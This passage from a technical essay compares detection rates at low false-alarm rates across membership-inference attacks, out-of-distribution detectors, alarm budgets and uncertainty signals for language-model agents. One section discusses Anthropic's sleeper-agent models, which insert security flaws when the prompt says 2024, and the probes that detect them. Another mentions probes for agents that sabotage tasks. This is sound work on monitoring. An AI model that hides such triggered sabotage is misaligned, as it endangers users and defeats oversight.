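| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,002 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 101,000 | 100,200 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, the selective attack finds about 100 times as many members. At 0.1% it finds only twice as many, because half of the members it finds are lucky guesses. A skill confined to a small group of cases shows up clearly only when the false-alarm rate is well below that group's share of all cases.

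A privacy attack is a serious breach even if it reliably exposes only one person in a thousand, but a gate must stop a much larger share of harmful actions to be useful.

### How the measure reordered real attacks

Carlini and colleagues tested existing attacks on a classifier they had trained on 25,000 small photographs (the members) from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, with another 25,000 as non-members. The simplest attack flags images with low loss as members, because models tend to have lower loss on their training images. Loss is low when the model is confident in the right answer. The attack was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, all were non-members. The attack was good at recognising non-members, but below a false-alarm rate of 20% it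 was no better than chance at finding members.

The trouble is that some images are easy, and the model has a low loss on them whether or not it trained on them. Carlini and colleagues' own attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), corrects for this. The attacker trains up to 256 "shadow models" on random subsets of similar data, so that half of them have seen a given image and half have not. For each model, the attacker takes the confidence $p$ in the image's correct label and converts it to $\phi = \log(p/(1-p))$, which roughly follows a normal distribution. The attacker then fits one normal distribution to the models that saw the image and another to those that did not. The score is the ratio of the two densities at the target model's own value:

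$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\phi \mid \text{image in training data})}{p(\phi \mid \text{image not in training data})}.$$

LiRA approximates the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on the true ratio gives the highest possible detection rate at any fixed false-alarm rate.

The table compares LiRA with four earlier attacks. The shadow-model classifier trains a neural network to recognise members from a model's outputs. The per-image threshold adjusts the loss for each image's difficulty. The outlier attack makes confident guesses only about unusual images.

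| Attack | Accuracy | Detection at 0.1% | Detection at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow-model classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Per-image threshold | 56.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Outlier attack | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

LiRA ranks first on every measure, but the order of the other attacks depends on the measure. The outlier attack has the lowest accuracy in the table but the second-highest detection rate at 0.1% false alarms. AUROC was also a poor guide to detection at low false-alarm rates. When Carlini and colleagues varied the quantity that LiRA takes from the model's output, every version had an AUROC between 68% and 72%, but these detection rates differed by orders of magnitude.

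In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) found that one attack had a higher AUROC than another but detected fewer members at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. A single threshold for all images had an AUROC of 0.600 but detected only 0.1% of members, which is chance level. A version of LiRA that needs less compute had an AUROC of 0.556 and detected 3.3%.

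### Log-log plots and their left-hand end

On an ordinary ROC plot 10 centimetres wide, false-alarm rates up to 0.1% take up a tenth of a millimetre, so Carlini and colleagues recommend logarithmic scales on both axes, which give each tenfold step the same length. If the plot runs from 0.001% to 100%, the rates up to 0.1% fill two fifths of its width. Chance performance is still a diagonal line. The uniform attack's curve stays close to that line throughout, while the selective attack's curve levels off at a detection rate of 0.1%. A level stretch on the left means the detector picks out some cases with near certainty.

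The logarithmic vertical scale suits privacy attacks better than gates. It spreads out the difference between detecting 0.1% and 1% of cases, but squeezes the difference between 90% and 99% into less than a hundredth of the plot's height. This matters for gates because one that catches 99% of harmful actions lets through only a tenth as many as one that catches 90%. For a gate with a high detection rate, it would probably be clearer to use a logarithmic scale only on the horizontal axis.

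The left-hand end of the plot can also mislead because it may depend on a handful of cases. Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 non-members and ran each attack ten times, so a false-alarm rate of 0.001% means two or three false alarms in total. The stretch from 0.001% to 0.01% covers only about 22 scores, but it is as wide on the plot as the stretch from 10% to 100%, which covers about 225,000.

Jebreel and colleagues show how fragile this region is. With about 25,000 non-members per model, a false-alarm rate of 0.001% allows a quarter of a false alarm, which in practice means none. When they chose the threshold using the target model's own members and non-members, the attack raised no false alarms and its precision was 100%. A real attacker does not have that information, so the researchers also chose thresholds using only the shadow models, after training all the models with standard measures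 against overfitting. The realised false-alarm rate on the target averaged 0.033%, or 33 times the intended rate. If 1% of the candidates were members, precision averaged 67%.

The flagged images also changed from run to run. Across 12 runs that differed only in their random seeds, LiRA flagged 4,833 images at least once at the 0.001% false-alarm setting, but only 367 of them (8%) every time. At 0.1%, 15% of the images flagged at least once were flagged every time. The overall ranking of images was more stable than the set of flagged images at either setting.

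### What a pooled detection rate still averages over

Detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate don't average over thresholds, but they still average over cases. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) illustrate this with an absurd privacy "defence" that reveals whether one person was in the training data and protects everyone else perfectly. This defence looks better as the dataset grows, even though that person has no privacy.

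The LiRA attack detected about 4% of CIFAR-10 training images at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models to measure the rate for each image separately and found 99.9% for the most exposed one. A gate's overall detection rate could hide similar differences. A gate that catches 60% of harmful actions might catch nearly all mistaken deletions and almost no misaddressed emails, so evaluators should report the rate for each kind of harm separately if they have enough cases.

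### The sleeper-agent probes

A forum post, *PSA*, brought Carlini and colleagues' recommendations to AI alignment research. Its author, who had worked on privacy, asked researchers building detectors of misaligned behaviour to report detection rates at 0.1%, 1% and 5% false alarms, and to plot ROC curves on log-log axes.

The post was a response to work by the AI company Anthropic on "sleeper agents", language models that its researchers had trained to behave well in one situation and harmfully in another. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. The researchers wanted to predict this behaviour from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt.

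Anthropic used a simple method. It gave the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along it. Several such probes had AUROCs above 99%. *PSA* points out that all the probes in two of Anthropic's graphs scored about 99%, and those in another scored between 97% and 99%. Scores this close together give little help in choosing a probe. *PSA* praises Anthropic for also enlarging the part of the curves below a 5% false-alarm rate, but readers could estimate detection rates only down to a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

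Monte M, one of the probe researchers, replied with a log-log plot and a table for the main probe:

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 96.8% |
| 1% | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 25.6% |

This probe could be useful for a gate with a false-alarm budget of 1%. With a budget of 0.1%, the gate would miss three quarters of the dangerous prompts, even though the probe's AUROC is above 99%. The table covers only one probe, so it does not show which probe is best at 0.1%.

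Anthropic also calculated false-alarm rates separately for coding questions and ordinary questions and reported the worse result, a precaution that would suit a gate. Its researchers cautioned that the probes may work so well because of how the sleeper agents were created, and may work less well on models that become deceptive on their own.

### False alarms at 95% detection

Researchers in out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike a model's training data, often report "FPR at 95% TPR", or FPR95, where lower is better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, lists it among the field's common measures. Many papers define FPR95 differently from what its name suggests, which is the share of ordinary inputs that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the unusual ones.

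*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ordinary inputs as the positive cases, so a false positive is an unusual input that the detector accepts. Its FPR95 is the share of unusual inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones. The detector then rejects 5% of ordinary inputs, which is a 5% false-alarm rate in the usual sense. This FPR95 is therefore the miss rate at 5% false alarms, or 1 minus the detection rate at that point.

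*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers cite one another but switch between the two definitions without explanation. Switching can reverse which signal scores better, as it does for the invented signals A and B in the example of 10,000 agent actions.

| Meaning of FPR95 | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that the gate misses when it lets 95% of harmless ones through | 38% | 76% |
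| Harmless actions that the gate stops when it catches 95% of harmful ones | 88% | 20% |

Both definitions were still in use in 2026. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ordinary inputs as positive, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in the experience of reinforcement-learning agents, treats anomalies as positive. For eight of the nine kinds of anomaly in *OOD-RL-Bench*, the detector with the best FPR95 also had the best AUROC, so measuring at a fixed operating point does not always change which detector ranks first.

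The choice of measure for a gate depends on which error the operator can limit in advance. If the operator limits interruptions, it makes sense to fix the false-alarm rate. If reviewers can handle a fixed number of cases, Flores and colleagues recommend measures such as recall at $K$, the share of all bad cases that score in the top $K$. Fixing detection at 95% makes sense when a gate, like a cancer test, has to catch nearly everything.

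A 95% target also depends heavily on the few bad cases that are hardest to detect. With 20 harmful mispredictions, the gate has to catch 19, so the second-lowest of the 20 scores sets the threshold. One odd case could move the measured false-alarm rate from 20% to 80%.

### How far the practice has spread

Jiménez-López and colleagues call detection at a low false-alarm rate the most appropriate measure for membership inference, but object that the lowest rate a test can measure depends on the test's size, so results from different tests are hard to compare. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports detection at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. *LeakBoost* (2026) uses detection at low false-alarm rates and partial AUC as its main measures and AUROC as a supplement. *DIME* (2026), which covers attacks against image generators, reports detection at a 1%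 false-alarm rate alongside AUROC.

Research on AI agents has also begun to report detection at fixed false-alarm rates. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes for falsehood on agents that sabotage their tasks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe detected steps after sabotage began at a rate 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3. The probes and monitors were closer in AUROC.

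## Setting the budget: alarms per day in a plant and the cost of stopping a robot

The burden of a 0.1% false-alarm rate depends on how often the detector makes a decision. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* tests algorithms that decide once a day whether an outbreak has begun. At a 0.1% rate, such an algorithm would raise roughly one false alarm every three years. A detector that decides every 30 seconds would raise about three a day at the same rate.

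An operator can set the budget by estimating how many interruptions the staff can handle, or by comparing what a false alarm costs with what a true one saves. The two methods can give very different budgets.

### Three false alarms a day

The expected number of false alarms per day is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the number of harmless decisions per day. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) applies this conversion to detectors of cyberattacks on industrial processes. The data came from a test facility that circulates liquid sodium and from a widely used simulator of a chemical plant. Blakely altered the recorded readings to imitate attacks, for example by adding drift to a sensor's readings or replaying old readings in place of live ones.

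A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% then gives about 3 false alarms a day, and 1% gives about 29. Blakely reports detection mainly at 0.1%.

Blakely chose this budget, and decided to report results at it, before seeing any results. The time between decisions is known in advance, so the number of alarms a day at each false-alarm rate is too. That number can't show that three alarms a day is acceptable and ten is too many, and Blakely leaves that judgement to each site. Blakely also set no standard for "adequate" detection, because it would have come after the results.

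The table shows the share of altered readings that the best detector of each type flagged at the 0.1% budget. It covers the seven kinds of attack that Blakely could apply to both processes. The classical detectors are mostly long-established statistical methods.

| Attack | Classical, real plant | Classical, simulator | Neural, real plant | Neural, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 6% | 100% | 1% | 34% |
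| Imitated operator changes | 100% | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% | 100% | 1% | 90% |
| Physically consistent shift | 100% | 100% | 2% | 41% |
| Loss of sensor precision | 100% | 100% | 0% | 79% |
| Replay of old readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sensor drift | 100% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

The neural detectors did far worse on the real plant than on the simulator. On another attack, which pins sensors at abnormal values, one neural detector had an AUROC of 0.965 on the real plant, but neither flagged more than about 10% of the altered readings at the 0.1% budget. The ranking of individual detectors differed somewhat less between the two processes than their detection rates did, though about 22% of pairs of detectors changed order.

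These figures probably understate how many attacks the neural detectors would detect. An hour-long attack covers 120 readings, so a detector that flags 10% of them raises about 12 alarms. But Blakely set the thresholds on the detectors' training data, so the false-alarm rates on new data may well be higher than 0.1%.

The budget is also stricter for some detectors than for others. One of the neural detectors produces 144 scores a day, about a twentieth as many as most of the others. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would raise about one false alarm a week. If the control room can handle three a day, this detector could run at 2%.

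### Alarm-budget curves

An alarm-budget curve avoids this problem by plotting the detection rate against the number of false alarms per day, per hour or per run. It covers only the range acceptable for the deployment. For a computer-use agent, which works by clicking and typing in ordinary programs, alarms per run may be the most natural unit.

If every decision is a separate case and every alarm a separate interruption, the curve of detection rate against false alarms per day is the left end of the ROC curve with the horizontal axis relabelled. In the plant, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% becomes 2.9 false alarms a day. The two curves differ when a detector has several chances to catch the same event, or when staff treat several alarms as one.

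Repeated chances raise the detection rate, because a single alarm at any point during an event is enough to catch it. Even a useless detector benefits. *Targeted Event Detection* (2010) imagines a monkey that ignores the data and raises an alarm with probability $\alpha$ at each step. Over an event lasting $W$ steps, the monkey's chance of raising at least one alarm is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^W.$$

A detector that raises alarms at random, with a decision every 30 seconds, has 120 chances to catch an hour-long event. It catches 11% of such events at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per decision and 70% at a rate of 1%. A detector under test that also catches 70% at the 1% rate is therefore no better than chance.

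Merging alarms changes the horizontal axis. Twenty-nine false alarms spread over a day interrupt the operator 29 times, but 29 in a row last less than 15 minutes and may amount to one interruption. An ROC curve treats these two cases alike. With merging, lowering the threshold can join two separate alarms into one, so the number of alarms can fall even though the alarm is on for more of the time. In the extreme case, an alarm that never switches off counts as one alarm and catches every event. In a study of warnings about low blood pressure during surgery, *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, Zhao (2026) prevents this by crediting each alarm with only one episode and giving a continuous alarm no further credit until it has switched off and on again.

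Curves of this kind go back to *Activity Monitoring* (Fawcett and Provost, 1999), which introduced the activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve. In a talk with the same title, Provost (2001) gives the example of a telephone customer who makes daytime calls from around New York, until short late-night calls from Boston begin to appear on the account. An alarm on the first fraudulent call is worth more than one on the fifth, because the company can act sooner. Provost notes that repeated alarms are not equally valuable, that delay can be expensive, and that evaluators should count false alarms per unit of time.

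An AMOC curve usually shows how long detection takes, not how many events are detected. *EigenEvent* (2014), a method for detecting disease outbreaks, plots the delay in days against false alarms per month. *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* (2021) reports the area under the AMOC curve for false-alarm rates below 5%, which is like a partial AUC except that lower is better. *A Generalization Of The Amoc Curve* (2006) also accounts for the chance that doctors notice an outbreak without help, which makes an alarm less valuable. A gate has to raise its alarm before the harmful action runs, so a late alarm is a miss, and detection rate is a better vertical axis than delay.

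The meaning of "false-alarm rate" also varies in this literature. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which evaluates fault detection in sensor networks, uses the term for the fraction of alarms that are false, or 1 minus precision. The paper counts only the earliest alarm for each fault, because that alarm prompts a network manager to open a repair ticket.

### Early warnings for 350 stocks

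*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (Singh, 2026) gives three points on an alarm-budget curve. Singh trained models to predict, up to ten trading days ahead, when an established statistical test would begin to flag each of 350 US stocks. The test flags periods when a price accelerates too much to be a random walk.

Singh merged alerts for the same stock that came within five days of each other. A merged alert was false if no flagged episode began in the next ten trading days, and an episode was caught if an alert came in the ten trading days before it. For each budget, Singh chose a threshold on earlier data and kept it fixed for the test. Budgets are in false alerts per security-year (one stock watched for a year). The last column estimates what random alerts would catch at the same realised burden, using the monkey's formula with ten chances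 per episode.

| Target budget | Realised false alerts | Episodes caught | Median warning, trading days | Random alerts would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 11.5% | 5.4 | 2% |
| 1 | 1.03 | 24.1% | 5.9 | 4% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 42.5% | 6.5 | 6% |

At one false alert per security-year, somebody watching all 350 stocks would get about 350 false alerts a year, or 1.4 every trading day. Whether that is too many depends on how long each alert takes to check.

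An alarm-budget curve should show realised burdens on the horizontal axis, not targets, because a model can exceed its target. The model in the table was trained on a small sample with a high share of positive cases. At a target of 0.5 false alerts per security-year, it caught 11.5% of episodes, while a model trained on all the data caught 15.3%. But the full-data model raised 1.16 false alerts per security-year, more than twice its budget. When the small-sample model raised 1.03, it caught 24.1%. Its advantage may not hold elsewhere, because Singh had only five test periods, and in one of them the full-data model ranked the cases almost backwards.

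A budget for false alarms can also exclude many of the alarms that people hear. In Zhao's study of surgery, one rule caught 96 of 589 episodes of low blood pressure (16.3%) with 0.23 false alarms per hour, within a budget of 0.25. But it raised 0.45 alarms per hour in total. Most of the others repeated a warning or sounded during an episode. These did not count as false, but people would still have to attend to them.

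### What a false alarm costs a robot

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false alarms are worth accepting for simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A monitor watches each attempt at a task. If it raises an alarm, the robot stops, the scene resets and the robot starts again. The false-alarm rate is the share of otherwise successful attempts that the monitor interrupts.

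A failed attempt needs a reset anyway, so a true alarm saves only the time that the robot would have wasted before failing. A false alarm adds an unnecessary reset and a new attempt, minus the time that the interrupted attempt would still have taken. The break-even false-alarm rate, $f^*$, is the rate at which the savings and the extra costs are equal:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{1 - c\,(T_s - t_{fa}) + C_{\text{never}}}.$$

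The table defines the terms and gives their values for OpenVLA-OFT, one of the two robot models, on a set of 481 task variants. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for a while. Costs are measured in resets, so the 1 in the denominator is the cost of the reset itself.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Share of attempts that fail | 0.137 |
| $d$ | Share of failures that raise an alarm | 0.879 |
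| $c$ | Cost of one time step | 0.00103 |
| $T_f$ | Length of a failed attempt, in steps | 220 |
| $t_d$ | Average step of a true alarm | 133 |
| $T_s$ | Average length that the wrongly stopped attempts would have had | 116 |
| $t_{fa}$ | Average step of a false alarm | 61.9 |
| $C_{\text{never}}$ | Average cost of completing a task with no monitor | 0.297 |

Each true alarm saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.090 resets. Each false alarm wastes the equivalent of 1 − 0.056 + 0.297 = 1.24 resets, nearly 14 times as much. For every attempt that would succeed, there are 0.159 failures, and the monitor catches 0.140 of those 0.159. The break-even false-alarm rate is therefore 0.140 × 0.090 / 1.24, or 1.01%.

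Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tuned the monitor's threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on separate data. On the test data, the false-alarm rate was 7.25%, about seven times the break-even rate. Acting on the alarms raised the average cost of completing a task by 28%, from 0.297 to 0.381 resets. With the other robot model, $\pi_{0.5}$, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

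Even an ideal detector, which recognises every failure at the first step, would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.8% to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% with $\pi_{0.5}$, depending on which successful attempts it interrupted and when. A 5% false-alarm rate, a typical target for such monitors, would therefore lose money however well the monitor detected failures.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues evaluated 15 combinations of monitor and test set on five commonly used measures of detection and timing, three of them versions of AUROC. The monitor was clearly better than the reference value in 61 of the 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 combinations clearly cost less than never intervening.

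One reason is that every failed attempt in the data ran until the time limit at step 220, so an attempt's length alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers scored only the early part of each attempt, the AUROC of the monitor in the table fell from 0.979 to 0.637. A rule that stopped any OpenVLA-OFT attempt still running at step 168 added 0.004 resets per task compared with never intervening, while the monitor added 0.084.

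### Prices, failure rates and cheaper responses

The low break-even rates depend on an assumption about how time compares with resets. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues count the time for a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a reset. That might be right if a person has to walk over and rearrange the scene, but not if the robot can do it. They also tried counting a typical attempt as half a reset. By their formula, the monitor's break-even rate with OpenVLA-OFT would then be about 4.0%, four times as high but still below the realised 7.25%. Acting on the alarms was still worse than ignoring them, by 0.055 resets per task.

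More frequent failures also raise the limit, because there are then more failures for each successful attempt. In one test with a deliberately weakened robot model, 34% of attempts failed, and a different monitor, which uses the model's internal activations, saved the equivalent of 0.043 resets per task.

A less disruptive response to alarms should also raise the limit. If a false alarm caused a tenth of the loss and a true one still prevented as much, the break-even rate in the table's example would rise from 1% to 10%, and the monitor would be worth using. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested such a response as a replacement for resetting. The robot freezes, lowers and releases the object if its hand is closed, pulls back and then carries on, which takes 20 or 30 steps in all. This reduced the extra loss from acting on alarms by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, but in the main tests no monitor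 was clearly better than never intervening.

A less disruptive response can also do less good. In half of the 66 OpenVLA-OFT failures, the recovery routine never had a good chance of success. In the other half, its last good chance came at a median of step 64. The monitor's true alarms came later, at step 133 on average. Recovery may be easier for software agents, which can often try another approach after an action is blocked, as in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

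The limit of 2.0% to 3.3% should not be applied to gates that prevent serious harm. In the *RESCUE* simulation, which leaves out physical damage, an undetected failure wastes some time and ends in a reset, so a true alarm can never prevent much loss. A gate that stops an agent from deleting a customer's database prevents a far larger loss.

The break-even false-alarm rate is the number of detected bad cases per harmless case, multiplied by the value of a true alarm and divided by the cost of a false one. In the invented example, signal A gates 10,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful mispredictions. If preventing one harmful action is worth 100 pauses, signal A breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 13%.

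A gate that runs at its break-even rate gains nothing. At 13%, signal A catches about 13 harmful actions, worth 1,300 pauses, and causes about 1,300 needless pauses. At 1%, it catches 12 and causes 100 needless pauses, for a net gain of 1,100. The break-even rate is therefore the highest false-alarm rate an operator should accept, and the best threshold usually gives a much lower one. The calculation also doesn't account for reviewers who stop reading alarms when there are too many. If reviewers can handle only 50 alarms in those 10,000 actions, the gate has to run at a false-alarm rate below 0.5%, whatever the break-even rate is.

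## Uncertainty scores for language-model agents: what an AUROC of 0.85 leaves open

An operator with a false-alarm budget needs to know how many bad actions a signal catches within it. Published tests of uncertainty signals for language-model agents rarely report that number. The best signal in a large 2026 comparison averaged an AUROC of 0.85, which could mean catching half of the bad cases at a 1% false-alarm rate or hardly any of them. Most tests also measure whether a signal predicts that a run will fail, for example by ending in a wrong answer, whereas a gate should catch actions that will do damage even though the agent expected them to be harmless.

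### Four kinds of signal

The simplest signal is stated confidence. The agent is instructed to rate its confidence in each step from 0 to 100, and the uncertainty is 100 minus that rating. This adds almost no overhead and works with any model. But Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, point out that stated confidence lacks a theoretical basis and becomes inflated and unreliable as an agent's record fills up with noisy material.

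The second kind of uncertainty score uses token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the chosen token had probability $p$, its negative log-likelihood is $-\log p$, which is zero when the model was certain and grows as $p$ falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood over the tokens in a step. Entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, is calculated over all possible tokens and is high when the probability is spread widely among them. These measures need no extra computation, but many leading models do not release the probabilities. The measures also mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about substance. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an opinion question for which a model's probabilities are spread over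 many phrasings of the same view.

Another approach is to sample the model several times at the same point and measure how much the samples disagree. If three of four samples propose the same action, agreement is 0.75. Semantic entropy refines this by first grouping the samples by meaning, so that "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as one answer. Sampling multiplies the computation needed for every step, and it fails when the model is consistently wrong, as in a mathematics example from Liang and colleagues where the samples all agree on the same wrong answer.

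The fourth kind measures the spread of a world model's predicted outcomes. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a model to predict what a machine-learning program will print when it runs. The model first predicts how the run will end, choosing among 82 classes that include a clean finish and the various types of error. With $p(c \mid x)$ as the probability of class $c$ for program $x$, the uncertainty is

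$$u(x) = 1 - \max_c\, p(c \mid x).$$

If the model gives a clean finish a probability of 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.1. This is the closest of the four scores to what a gate needs, because it concerns the outcome of an action rather than the agent's choice of action. But it only distinguishes outcomes that fall into different classes. A program that runs without an error but deletes the wrong files would count as a clean finish, so the uncertainty could be close to zero.

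### From steps to runs

A gate that checks each action can use that step's score directly. To grade a whole run, researchers have to reduce its step scores to one number, usually the mean, the maximum or the last score.

A run's uncertainty score can depend heavily on how the scores from its steps are combined. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to identify a school headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent stated confidences of 70, 65, 60, 55, 85, 90 and 95 over seven steps, and it found the right man. If uncertainty is 100 minus confidence, the run scores 45 by the maximum across steps, 26 by the mean and 5 by the last step. A gate that fired whenever confidence fell below 80 would have raised four false alarms in this successful run.

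A poor choice of how to summarize a signal over a run can even reverse it. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on a Chinese web-search benchmark, Li and colleagues found that the highest perplexity in a run predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.557, while the mean perplexity had an AUROC of 0.273. Failed runs mostly had lower mean perplexity than successful ones.

Oh and colleagues derive a rule for combining uncertainty across steps. For entropy and negative log-likelihood, the uncertainty of a whole run is the sum of the uncertainties of its steps, each given what came before. The full sum also includes the uncertainty of replies from the user and the tools, which most methods leave out. The sum tends to grow with the length of the run, and length alone can be informative, so a plain token count is a rival signal.

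When several agents work together, one agent's mistake can mislead the next. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, therefore pass uncertainty along with the messages. If step $v$ has its own uncertainty $u_v$ and draws on earlier steps $p$ with uncertainties $r_p$, its total uncertainty is

$$r_v = 1 - (1-u_v)\prod_{p}\,(1-\alpha_{pv}\, r_p),$$

where $\alpha_{pv}$ is the probability that the agent accepts a mistaken message instead of challenging it. For example, a step with an uncertainty of 0.1 that draws on one message with an uncertainty of 0.4, and would accept a mistake half the time, has a total uncertainty of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The formula assumes that the various errors are independent, and the agents themselves report the values of $\alpha_{pv}$.

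### Confidence along the run

In the large comparison, Li and colleagues tested five openly available models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on three sets of hard research questions, giving 15 combinations of model and benchmark. They used 200 questions from BrowseComp, which requires persistent web searching, 289 from its Chinese counterpart, and 157 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each agent could search the web and read pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls, and attempted every question eight times, for a total of about 25,800 runs. A language model judged whether the final answer was correct.

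Confidence stated at the last step was the best signal in almost every combination where the researchers compared single runs, with AUROCs from 0.744 to 0.921. Disagreement between the eight attempts did slightly worse in most combinations where they tried it, and it requires eight runs instead of one.

The results were very different earlier in the run. For runs of at least 11 steps, the researchers calculated the AUROC of the latest stated confidence at each tenth of the run. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks.

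| Model | 20% of the way | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.876 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.647 | 0.820 |

No signal averaged above 0.60 across all 15 combinations at the halfway point, and none reached 0.70 even at 90%. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

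The wording of the request may not explain the weak early results. At each step, the main experiments asked for the agent's confidence that the step would find useful information, not its confidence in the final answer. Li and colleagues also tried two versions that asked for the probability of reaching the correct answer. With one model on two benchmarks, confidence was again weak early on and rose sharply at the end.

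The paper's explanation is that agents often switch from one line of search to another, so early confidence concerns a path that the agent later abandons. The paper identifies these switches by phrases like "let me try a different approach". On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. In GLM-4.7's runs on the hardest BrowseComp questions, the AUROC of confidence was 0.490 just before the last switch and 0.742 five steps after it. The increase was similar on easier questions.

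This evidence is suggestive, but the steps after the last switch are also nearer the end, when the agent has learned more. Early confidence was also weak on Humanity's Last Exam, even though switching was less common there, with a switch detected in 37% of runs.

The results on TerminalBench 2.0 are more relevant to a gate, because the agent in its 89 tasks types commands that change files and programs. Switches were less frequent there, and confidence halfway through was more informative, with AUROCs of 0.655, 0.717 and 0.781 for the three models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that lasting changes commit an agent to its path, so early steps affect the outcome more. Early confidence may therefore be more useful where actions do lasting damage than results on the research questions would indicate, although these tests measured whether the task failed and not whether an action did harm.

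The researchers recommend waiting for the agent's final confidence score and restarting the run if it is low. In their tests, this gave more correct answers than pausing mid-run, for a similar number of steps. This is good advice for an agent that only reads web pages, but if an agent deletes a database at step 12, a low score at step 40 comes too late to prevent it.

### What 0.85 implies at a 1% false-alarm rate

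An AUROC of 0.85 only loosely limits detection at low false-alarm rates. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a signal with this AUROC could detect anywhere from none to about 86% of bad cases. A signal that detects nothing until the false-alarm rate reaches 15%, and everything after that, has an AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC is the same if detection jumps from zero to about 86% at a false-alarm rate of 1% and stays there until the signal flags everything.

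Assuming a shape for the scores narrows this down. Suppose that the harmless cases' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the bad cases' scores follow one with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between a random bad score and a random harmless one is then also normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $1+\sigma^2$, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right),$$

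where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For an AUROC of 0.85, $\mu$ has to be $1.036\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. A false-alarm rate of $f$ requires a threshold of $z_f = \Phi^{-1}(1-f)$, which is 2.326 for 1%. The detection rate is the share of bad cases above that threshold:

$$\text{TPR}(f) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - z_f}{\sigma}\right).$$

The table gives the detection rate for three values of $\sigma$, all with the same AUROC of 0.85.

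| False-alarm rate | Bad cases twice as spread out ($\sigma$ = 2) | Equal spread ($\sigma$ = 1) | Half the spread ($\sigma$ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 50% | 19% | 1% |
| 5% | 63% | 43% | 17% |
| 10% | 70% | 57% | 40% |
| 20% | 77% | 73% | 74% |

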